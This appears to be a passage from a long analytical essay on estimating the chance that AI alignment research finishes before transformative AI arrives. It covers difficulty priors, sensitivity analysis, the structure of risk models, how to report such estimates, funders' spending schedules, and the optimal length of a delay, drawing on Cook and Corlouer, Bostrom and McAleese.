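Putting more probability on extreme difficulty leaves less for lower levels of difficulty. Raising the upper limit from 5 million to 5 billion researcher-years adds ten doublings to the original ten, so each doubling's share of the probability falls from 10% to 5%. Half of the probability then lies above 5 million researcher-years, a total the field doesn't reach by any of the four arrival dates. The chance of finishing therefore halves at every date, for example from 31% to 15% after ten years.

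As with the aunt's house, making the worst cases worse wouldn't change the answer if their probability stayed the same. We could move the 37% of the probability that lies beyond the field's reach to a trillion researcher-years, and the answer would still be 19%. Raising the limit to 5 billion lowers the answer because it increases the share beyond reach from 37% to 68%.

It is better to ask a forecaster how likely alignment is to need more work than the field could do by the latest plausible deadline than to ask for the highest possible *D*. The probability that the prior puts on low difficulty also affects the answer. A Pareto prior with an α of 1 gives a higher answer than a prior with an upper limit of 10 times, because it puts 50% on the next doubling of effort, compared with 30%. This is true even though the Pareto prior puts about 1% on alignment needing more work than the field could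 do in time, and the other prior puts none there.

### How slowly failure would settle the question

Suppose a forecaster gives equal odds to upper limits of 1,000 times and 1 million times the effort so far, and ten more years of research then fail to solve alignment. That failure had a 69% chance under the lower limit and an 85% chance under the higher one, so the probability of the higher limit rises only from 50% to 55%. In the running example, transformative AI has a 70% chance of arriving within those ten years.

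*Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities* makes a more general version of this argument. Astronomers who start with different beliefs about an asteroid end up with similar estimates of the risk, because routine observations of its orbit are evidence about whether it will hit us. With a catastrophe that has never happened, another year without one fits an optimistic theory about as well as a pessimistic one. People can even draw opposite conclusions from the same event. If a new AI model finds many unknown security holes, one person may conclude that capabilities are advancing faster than our ability to control them, while another expects the scare to produce better regulation.

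The post concludes that a precise probability for such a catastrophe measures the forecaster's framework and not the world. That seems too strong for alignment research, which also produces evidence about why methods fail and whether they still work on larger models. But the post usefully suggests that people who disagree should choose an observable event in advance and agree which way it would move their estimates. For instance, two forecasters could agree that if this year's alignment methods stop working on next year's models, both will raise their probability that *D* is very large.

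### What stays the same when the tail changes

The choice of tail may matter less for comparisons than for the overall probability. If so, people who disagree about that probability could still agree on which changes help most and how much doubling the effort is worth. We can test this by making four changes under each of the six priors.

| Prior for *D* | No change | Twice the annual effort | 50% growth | Dates twice as far off | Ten times the annual effort |
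|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At most 10 times the effort so far | 49% | 62% | 57% | 72% | 91% |
| At most 1,000 times | 19% | 26% | 29% | 37% | 45% |
| At most 1 million times | 10% | 13% | 15% | 20% | 23% |
| Pareto, α = 1 | 60% | 72% | 68% | 79% | 92% |
| Pareto, α = 0.3 | 29% | 38% | 38% | 47% | 58% |
| Pareto, α = 0.1 | 12% | 16% | 17% | 22% | 26% |

Most of the ranking is the same in all six rows, with ten times the effort helping most and later arrival dates second. But twice the effort helps more than faster growth when alignment is probably fairly easy, and less when the tail is heavy. This is because extra researchers help straight away, while faster growth has most of its effect after ten or twenty years, when an easy problem would probably be solved anyway. People who disagree about how heavy the tail is could therefore disagree about whether to hire researchers now or invest in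 faster growth.

The benefit of doubling the annual effort depends on the prior, ranging from 3 to 13 percentage points. That is a factor of about four, compared with a factor of six for the overall probability. The chance that the next doubling of *total* effort succeeds varies even more, from 5% to 50%, a factor of ten.

The effect of doubling annual research effort varies much less if we keep the original prior and change the other inputs. Doubling adds 7 percentage points at the baseline, 6 if the field grows 50% a year, 7 if the dates are twice as far off, and 9 if the field is already doing ten times as much work. The overall probability varies more across these cases, from 19% to 45%. So two people with the same difficulty prior can disagree about timelines and still roughly agree on how much doubling the effort would help.

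*Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* gives a reason to expect some stability, and all six priors fall well within its range. But that range runs from a 1% to a 100% chance of success per doubling, so it hardly narrows the possibilities here. When a reader asked whether the post assumed its conclusion, the reply was that it assumed tractability doesn't change much with how neglected a problem is, which implies the conclusion.

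The second table shows an effect that the first misses because it changes only one input at a time. Ten times the effort adds 26 points at the baseline, but 42 with the lowest limit on *D* and 13 with the highest. *How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis* calls one-at-a-time testing the most popular practice in the literature and offers a geometric proof that it is inefficient. If the possible inputs form a cube, all the one-at-a-time tests lie inside the largest ball that fits in it. With three inputs the ball fills about half the cube, but with ten it fills only 0.25%. *Why so many published sensitivity analyses are false*, a review by Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues, finds the same kind of fault in published work. A simulation that draws all the inputs at once avoids the problem.

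### Uncertainty about the form of the model

Changing the input numbers doesn't test the equation that combines them. Bates reports that the calculation behind the 1.6% risk of catastrophe passed several sensitivity checks. Bates is also "absolutely confident" in the mechanism that produces the low figure, but adds that this depends on certain structural assumptions.

A modeller with experience in health economics measured how much one such assumption mattered. They had searched several forums for formal models of AI risk and found only one published structure, Carlsmith's. In it, a catastrophe happens only if every step in a series goes wrong, so the risk is the product of the steps' probabilities. It doesn't include the possibility that researchers solve alignment while those steps are unfolding.

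The modeller kept the steps and their probabilities but added the time each one takes. The new model has three possible outcomes: a catastrophe from out-of-control AI, a solution to alignment, and an unrelated catastrophe such as a pandemic. Whichever comes first prevents the others. The modeller ran the simulation thousands of times, drawing the durations at random from a 2022 survey of people interested in AI risk. The probabilities were held fixed at their averages so that any change in the result would come from the new structure.

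The estimated risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI fell from 9.8% to 6.7%. This may be because about 20% of survey respondents expected a solution before a catastrophe. The median dates were 2054 to 2057 for a catastrophe, if it happened, and 2060 for a solution, so a model using only the medians would have alignment arriving just too late every time. In the new model, assuming that advanced AI is invented in 2070 instead of 2024 roughly halved the risk.

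Part of the fall came from cases where another disaster happened first. The modeller also treated alignment as a single step that removes the risk completely, and admitted that some survey questions were ambiguous. The 6.7% estimate therefore isn't necessarily more accurate than the 9.8% one, but the exercise does show that changing a model's structure can cut the estimated risk by about a third even if nobody revises their probabilities.

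Reversing the structure can have an even larger effect. Soares has objected that Carlsmith's model treats catastrophe as something that needs many things to go wrong, when survival may need many things to go right. With six steps that each have an 80% chance, the risk is 26% if catastrophe needs all six and 74% if survival does. Grossi makes a related criticism in *What are the odds?* (2025) of models in which disaster has to get past several layers of protection. He argues that the relationships between the layers make disaster more likely than it first appears, even for someone with no reason to favour any outcome.

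The running example is just as sensitive to its form. Requiring 12 years of serial time lowers the answer from 19% to 6%, because only the 20-year date is then late enough. Adding 100,000 AI labour-years with an uncertain conversion rate raises it to 32%. Linking difficulty to the arrival date can move it anywhere from 6% to 30%. Giving half the weight to the original version and a quarter each to the serial-time and AI-labour versions produces an average of 19% again. That average is a reasonable best guess, but reporting it alone would hide the range of 6% to 32% across versions.

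Timeline forecasts also depend on modeling assumptions. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the AI Futures Project's views changed more because of improvements to its model than because of new evidence. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* describes a disagreement over whether the length of coding tasks AI can complete grows exponentially or faster, and says the choice can lead to "vastly different predictions".

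Lifland set his own median for full automation of coding at mid-2032, later than the new model's late 2030, to allow for unknown mistakes and possible shortages of training data. He had made a similar adjustment to the previous model and was glad he did. Since then, the group's forecasts have moved much earlier. An allowance for unknown mistakes should therefore widen the distribution in both directions, because nobody knows whether the mistakes make the forecast too early or too late.

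### In defence of rough models

People who publish rough models seldom claim that the numbers are reliable. The AI Futures Project says that only some of its model's inputs rest on data and the rest are intuitive guesses. It thinks the model is still worth having because readers can see which arguments and trends matter most to the forecasters, and can change any guess they reject. *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models* (titotal, 2025) goes well beyond changing guesses and criticises the group's earlier models at length. One of the forecasters replied that this was a reason to publish even a badly flawed model, since nobody could have written the critique if the reasoning had stayed private.

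*A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* describes a dispute outside AI, among 22 organisations in California. Using a model turned the discussion towards specific assumptions and options, and 20 of the organisations ended up supporting the same plan, which became law. AI risk is a harder case, because the organisations in California could presumably check more of their assumptions. *The practical value of flawed models*, a response to titotal, makes a more modest case for modelling. It argues that it isn't clear anyone has a plan for AI governance that works well whatever happens, so people who refuse to use a flawed model may just be relying on unstated assumptions instead.

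Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject this kind of estimate in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, which describes the process as speculation "laundered through pseudo-quantification". They worry that a guess gains authority when someone turns it into a number. A Metaculus employee replied that stating probabilities lets us keep track of who makes accurate predictions. That is a good answer for forecasts that resolve every few months, but a weaker one for a single event like the arrival of transformative AI, after which there may be no chance to use what we learned about who was accurate.

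Decimal places make the problem worse. *Safety timelines*, for example, calculated a chance of 58.73% in 2022 from a guessed solution date. *AI X-Risk* puts the risk of a catastrophe from misaligned general AI by 2070 at 1.68%, plus or minus 1.25 points. The high end of that range is almost seven times the low end, so the 8 in 1.68 is meaningless. In the running example, raising the upper limit on *D* from 5 million to 6 million researcher-years lowers the answer from 19.4% to 18.9%. A forecaster would have to know which of those limits was right to justify even one decimal place.

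A narrow margin of error can be misleading, because running a simulation more times makes its average more precise without improving its assumptions. One simulation of losing control of AI put the expected severity at 1.85 on a scale from 1 to 10, with a 90% interval from 1.75 to 1.96. Its author attributes the narrow intervals to the model's consistency.

### Separating ignorance from chance

Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, thinks a single probability is the wrong format for a question where ignorance matters more than randomness. If you have seen three faces of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank, you might put the probability of rolling a star at 1/3, the share of stars among the faces you have seen. But you know of only one star among all six faces, so your evidence for a star, which Lohn calls Belief, is 1/6. Up to four faces could have stars, so the Plausibility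 of a star is 4/6. The gap between 1/6 and 4/6 comes from the three faces you haven't seen.

The same stated probability can describe very different states of knowledge, and a policymaker would want to know which one an estimate reflects. An expert with strong evidence on both sides, 25% for a catastrophe and 75% against, gives a probability of 25%. So does an expert with 0.1% for, 0.3% against and 99.6% ignorance.

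Lohn admits that the method has its own problems. Suppose two independent experts are 15% and 20% confident of a catastrophe. Their combined Belief is 32% if they assign the rest of their confidence to ignorance, but one standard rule gives 4% if they assign it to there being no catastrophe. Experts also have to estimate their own ignorance, which may be no easier than estimating a probability. But Lohn's advice to assess the strength of the evidence for an outcome separately from the strength of the evidence against it is simple enough to use anywhere.

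### What to report

An estimate of whether alignment research will finish in time should come with a range, the assumption that drives the range, and a date. For the running example, the six priors in the second table give 10–60% for human effort alone. With the illustrative point masses, the range is 22–60%. We could report this as follows:

The December 2026 estimate of the chance that alignment research finishes before transformative AI arrives is roughly 20–60%. It depends mainly on how likely alignment is to need far more work than the field could do by then. The estimate assumes that AI does none of the research and that the difficulty of alignment is unrelated to when transformative AI arrives.

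The statement can give a central figure of 30% beside the range, as long as it names the prior that produced it. The range covers only the choice of prior, so the statement has to list the other large assumptions separately. Readers who disagree with the 30% can then say whether they object to the prior's tail or to leaving out AI labour.

The date matters because the inputs can change within months. In the running example, if a new forecast moved the 10% probability assigned to arrival in 20 years to arrival in two years, the baseline without point masses would fall from 19% to 14%. Lifland and colleagues come close to this standard in their forecast of 10 November, which gives a range and states its main assumption. They warn that they published quickly and may have made modelling errors, but they think these are very unlikely to undermine the main conclusions.

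## Using the estimate to decide on spending and delay

A decision depends on how much each available action changes the chance of finishing in time, so a funder can't decide whether to pay for more research from a 30% estimate alone. Someone could reach 30% by believing that alignment has a 30% chance of happening by default and is otherwise impossible, in which case no amount of money or time would help. In the running example, the probability is also about 30% with the point masses included, but doubling the field's annual effort adds 5 percentage points.

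### More researchers or more time

Without the point masses, the running example gives a 19% chance. The table shows how many percentage points each of three changes would add. The first is a one-off addition of 1,000 researcher-years of work, done before the earliest arrival date. The second is the field doing 10% more work every year from now on. The third is a one-year delay to transformative AI, during which the field keeps growing.

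| Arrival | Chance of finishing | 1,000 extra researcher-years now | 10% more work every year | One year of delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 6% | +1.8 | +0.5 | +3.0 |
| 5 years | 15% | +1.0 | +0.9 | +3.1 |
| 10 years | 31% | +0.3 | +1.2 | +3.2 |
| 20 years | 63% | under 0.1 | +1.4 | +3.2 |
| Weighted average | 19% | +1.1 | +0.8 | +3.1 |

Matching the benefit of the year of delay would take either about 3,100 extra researcher-years now, roughly three times what the field does in a year, or a field that did 40% more work every year. The delay helps about equally whenever AI arrives. A burst of extra work helps mainly if AI arrives soon, because as the field grows, the burst becomes a small share of all the work done. A permanently larger field helps more if AI arrives late.

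Extra time is even more valuable if some of the research has to happen in order. If the research needs 12 years of serial work, the chance in the running example is 6%, and doubling the annual effort adds only one percentage point. A two-year delay adds eight points, because it moves the ten-year arrival date to year 12, which leaves enough time for the serial work.

A funder may still do better to spend on research than on delay, because it can hire researchers without anyone's permission, while delaying AI by a year requires the agreement of companies or governments. The comparison also holds only if alignment research continues at full speed during the delay, which it may not if researchers need new models to study.

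### A model of when to spend

Funders also have to decide when to spend. Money they keep can earn a return and pay for more work later, unless general AI arrives first. Cook and Corlouer modelled this choice in October 2022 by imagining a single funder who controls all the philanthropic money for AI safety.

The funder can buy research or influence over AI developers, and the two together determine how prepared people are. The chance that general AI goes well is an S-shaped function of preparedness, and the funder tries to make the average of that chance over all possible arrival dates as high as possible. Without influence, the model reduces to three equations:

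*M*′ = *rM* − *x*

*R*′ = *x*^η

*U* = ∫ *p*(*t*) / (1 + e^(−*l*(*R*(*t*) − *R*₀))) d*t*

In the first equation, the fund *M* earns interest at rate *r* and shrinks by the yearly spending *x*. In the second, spending adds to the stock of research, *R*. If η is below 1, each extra dollar spent in a year adds less research than the one before. The third gives the average chance of success, *U*. It is the earlier integral over arrival dates, with an S-shaped curve in place of *F*(*N*(*t*)). *R*₀ is the amount of research that gives a 50% chance of success, and *l* sets how steeply the chance rises around that point.

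The full model has around 40 inputs. Research and influence both lose value over time, influence gets more expensive as others compete for it, and success counts for 2% less each year, mainly to allow for other catastrophes. Cook supplied the guesses and spent only about five minutes on some of them.

Cook set η to 0.3 for research, so doubling a year's spending makes research grow 2^0.3, or 1.23, times as fast, and doubling the growth takes ten times the money. Doubling the spending on influence makes it grow only 1.15 times as fast. In the running example, twice as many researchers do twice as much work. If ten times the money bought only twice the work in that example, the extra money would add 7 percentage points to the chance of finishing in time, instead of 26.

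Cook based the $4 billion starting fund on the wealth of a few donors. More than half of that wealth belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt less than three weeks after the model came out.

At the time, funders were spending at most about 3% of their capital on AI safety each year, which was less than the best rates in the model. The table gives rough averages for 2022 to 2030. "Easy", "medium" and "hard" mean a 25%, 10% or 4% chance of success if general AI had arrived in 2022.

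| Difficulty | Median arrival 2030 | Median arrival 2040 | Median arrival 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% a year | 18% a year | 15% a year |
| Medium | 30% a year | 12% a year | 10% a year |
| Hard | 35% a year | 8% a year | 5% a year |

The highest and lowest rates are both in the "hard" row. If general AI will probably arrive by 2030, money saved for later may never be useful. With more time, a funder facing a hard problem does better to let the fund grow until it can pay for the steep part of the S-curve.

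The size of the fund mattered much more than the timing of spending. The best schedule usually beat spending just the interest by only 5–15%, while the discounted chance of success was 0.32 with the standard budget, 0.09 with a tenth of it, and 0.67 with ten times as much. If the funder learned that general AI was six months away and could spend 10% of the fund in that time, the result was 36% better than with no warning. With a year's warning and 20% of the fund, it was 56% better.

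### What the S-curve assumes

In Cook and Corlouer's model, each extra unit of preparedness helps more than the last until the chance of success reaches 50%, which is one reason saving can be worthwhile. With a log-uniform prior, each extra unit always helps less than the last.

The S-curve also has a thin tail, meaning that it gives very little probability to alignment being vastly harder than expected. Each extra unit of preparedness multiplies the odds of success by the same factor, so going from 50% to 90% takes the same amount of preparedness as going from 10% to 50%, and that amount again brings the chance to almost 99%. With the running example's prior, going from 10% to 50% requires multiplying total effort by 16, and going from 50% to 90% requires multiplying it by 16 again. The steeply diminishing returns to money partly make up for the S-curve's thin tail.

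Cook and Corlouer leave out worlds where general AI would go well or badly whatever funders did. These worlds correspond to the point masses. Including them wouldn't change which schedule is best, because it would shrink the differences between all schedules in the same proportion. In the running example, every gain would shrink by a quarter. A funder can therefore choose between two spending schedules without deciding how likely alignment by default is.

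Cook and Corlouer worry most that their model doesn't properly include research funded by others. If others fund a lot of research, the funder's own schedule hardly matters. They also couldn't explain their result that the funder should spend faster both when research is highly serial and when it is highly parallel. Their method of solving the equations doesn't always find the best schedule.

A month later, Cook added a version that draws nearly all the inputs at random instead of using single guesses. The best constant spending rate in this version was 4–6% a year. If the rate could change in 2030, the best was about 8% before and 6% after. Cook used few samples, but this is better evidence than the original table because it doesn't rely on one set of guesses. The result still supports spending more than 3%, but it doesn't support a general rule of spending anywhere near 35%.

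### Which arrival dates to plan for

The best spending schedule depends on the timeline forecast, so a better forecast has some value. *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule* (Cook, 2022) estimated that value using two forecasts with medians of 2027 and 2039. A funder who is nearly certain of the later forecast, then correctly becomes nearly certain of the earlier one, improves the result by about 40% by switching to the new best schedule. The gain is about 20% for a funder who correctly moves from the earlier forecast to the later one. If alignment is hard, though, the largest gains go to funders who were wrongly confident in the earlier forecast, presumably because they would otherwise have spent money they needed later.

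Moving less than 10 percentage points of probability from one forecast to the other brought almost no benefit, and even going from 40% to 60% brought very little. *Enough about AI timelines*, a post supporting a campaign to pause AI, makes a similar point without a model. It accepts that a good forecast can be worth making but argues that a plan is probably too fragile if every small update affects it.

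Wentworth (posting as johnswentworth, 2022) argued in *AGI Timelines Are Mostly Not Strategically Relevant To Alignment* that researchers could build, test and deploy their best current idea in about 18 months, and probably in less than six. He thought that until general AI is that close, they should improve their understanding and look for better ideas, whether it is 10 years away or 100. For recruitment, he thought timelines matter only if general AI is less than about five years away, because a talented beginner may need three to five years of study before making much progress.

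Several readers disagreed. One pointed out that the arrival date is evidence about the AI's design, and that research on looking inside today's models might fail completely on a different design. Wentworth agreed that the design matters a great deal, but thought people should forecast it directly instead of the date. Another reader replied that the date is itself informative. If the world lost the ability to make chips, for example, general AI would take much longer, and researchers would have time to discover designs that need less computing power.

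A third reader considered what kind of work could still produce useful results in time. The basic principles of aerodynamics were known decades before the Wright brothers tested early aircraft. Similarly, if general AI is less than ten years away, most of the important theory behind it probably exists already, and starting a research career that produces nothing for five years would be unwise. If it is less than five years away, the reader suggested becoming an engineer or getting to know the people who will build it.

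Even if Wentworth's rule was right in 2022, people who follow it can no longer ignore timelines. The curve fitted to Metaculus's July 2026 forecast gives general AI about a 24% chance of arriving within 18 months of December 2026 and a 55% chance within five years. Researchers now have to consider whether to start applying their best current ideas, and anyone training beginners has to consider whether those beginners will be ready in time.

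A person who is unsure when transformative AI will arrive also has to decide which possible dates to prepare for. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), another version of the research note that compared arrival in 2027, 2035 and 2045, examines the common view that people should concentrate on the early dates. "Leverage" means how much good a plan would do if AI arrived on a particular date. We can choose between plans by averaging each plan's leverage over the timeline distribution.

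The case for preparing for early dates is that fewer people are doing so and the risk of AI taking over is higher. But a later date gives people time to raise money, train researchers and understand the problem better. Forethought adds that preventing a takeover is worth more if the future would otherwise go well, which it thinks people have neglected. Its two authors estimate that a future without a takeover would be 30–50% better with the 2035 date than with the 2027 one. Cutting the risk of takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 case would therefore do as much good as cutting it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 case.

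The authors find it plausible that experienced researchers and policy specialists who can start at once meet this condition, and so should focus on early dates. Funders probably don't, because it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well in a year or two, and a later date might let them pay for large amounts of AI labour. The authors admit that they could easily have ranked 2027 and 2035 the other way round if they had made their estimates on a different day. Their distinction between types of resources seems more reliable, and it matches the pattern in the running example.

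### How long to wait

If people could choose when to launch superintelligence, they would have to weigh the safety gained by waiting against the harm done by waiting. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares the launch to risky surgery for a fatal illness. Safety work gradually lowers the risk that a launch kills everyone, but people keep dying of other causes in the meantime.

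Bostrom assumes that the average person has 40 years left to live, so about 2.5% of people die each year. After a successful launch, better medicine would keep everyone's risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, which gives a life expectancy of 1,400 years. On these assumptions, launching immediately would lengthen the average life even with a 97% risk of killing everyone, because 3% of 1,400 years is 42 years.

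Waiting can still be better than launching immediately. If *m*₀ is the yearly death rate before launch (1/40), *m*₁ is the rate afterwards (1/1,400) and *r* is the continuous rate at which safety work reduces the risk, people should wait until the risk has fallen to

(*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*)

This is Bostrom's formula for the best delay, rearranged. The last column of the table gives the resulting risk, and the other columns give his delays for three levels of initial risk.

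| Yearly fall in the risk | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 80% | Risk at which to stop waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | No delay | No delay | 14.3 years | 69% |
| 10% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 19% |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 3% |
| 99% | 9.5 months | 11.9 months | 1.1 years | 0.5% |

If the initial risk is 50%, an earlier launch is better when safety progress is either very slow or very fast. If the risk falls by 1% a year, the first year of waiting lowers it by only half a percentage point, which is too little to outweigh the deaths in that year. If it falls by 99% a year, nearly all of it is gone after one year, so there is little reason to wait longer. The longest delays come at rates in between, where waiting is worthwhile but the risk takes many years to fall.

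Most of the delays are under ten years because about 22% of the people alive today would die during a ten-year wait, so the wait has to lower the risk by a lot to be worthwhile for them. Other assumptions about what people value change the delay but not this pattern. With an initial risk of 50% that falls by 10% a year, discounting future years by 3% lengthens the delay from 9.4 to 11.3 years. If life after the launch is also twice as good, the delay shortens to 6.7 years.

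Bostrom also considers a pause after developers have built general AI but before they deploy it widely. He expects safety research to speed up at that point, because researchers can study the actual system and use it to help them. In one scenario, general AI is five years away and the risk falls by 5% a year until then. Once it exists, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for about four months and 25% a year for the next year, then more slowly. If the risk starts at 50%, the best pause lasts 1.3 years. His advice is to be "swift to harbor, slow to berth". For the running example, this would mean counting research done up to deployment, and some of the most useful work would come in the last year or so.

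### Counting future generations

Bostrom's results are based only on the interests of people alive now. In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he wrote that he wouldn't endorse this view all things considered. He thinks it may be one part of a more plausible ethical view, and so worth studying separately.

The assessment of delay changes greatly for someone who cares only about whether humanity survives. Individual deaths during the wait then don't count, and the drawback of waiting is the chance that something else destroys humanity first. Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) sets out this trade-off for a superintelligent system that is dangerous to deploy but can protect people from other threats, such as bioweapons.

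McAleese compared the same two risks in 2022. The risk from some dangers, such as asteroids and nuclear war, accumulates the longer we are exposed to them. Using estimates by the philosopher Toby Ord, McAleese put the total from these at about 0.003% a year. He guessed that a year of alignment research lowers the risk from AI by one percentage point, which is roughly 300 times as much. If the only other dangers were ones like asteroids and nuclear war, people could delay superintelligence for 1,000 years without much harm.

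New technologies are a bigger worry. Ord's figures for engineered pandemics and other human-made risks add up to about 8% over the century, close to his 10% for AI. An aligned superintelligence could help people through those dangers, so a very long delay might increase the total risk. But spread evenly over the century, 8% is only about 0.08 percentage points a year. Relying heavily on the one-point guess, McAleese concludes that a year's delay would probably help but a delay of hundreds of years probably wouldn't.

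If the risk from AI starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, the best delay in Bostrom's model is 9.4 years for people alive today. If we count only humanity's survival, the best delay is about 39 years with other existential risks at 8% a century, or about 71 years with only McAleese's 0.003% a year. So two people who agree on every fact about alignment can still disagree by decades about when to launch if only one of them gives weight to future generations.

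Critics worry about how people will use Bostrom's paper. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, reads it as an argument for accelerating AI, which he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. One participant in the online discussion expected people to quote the surgery comparison in favour of acceleration, but thought the calculation had almost no relevance to policy. Bostrom says that the analysis doesn't support any particular policy.

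Bostrom lists many ways a real delay could go wrong that none of these models include. A pause could come too early and make people unwilling to pause again when it would help more, or it could push the work into secret military programmes. If chips kept improving during the pause, AI could advance explosively once it ended. McAleese also worries about cheap hardware, because it would let more groups build superintelligence, including some too small to afford a safety team.

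Bostrom thinks a pause would cause fewer of these problems if a leading developer paused alone, giving up some of its lead, because the pause would end when a competitor caught up. But he estimates that current leads are only a few months, and in the running example a three-month delay raises the chance that alignment research finishes first by only about 0.8 percentage points.
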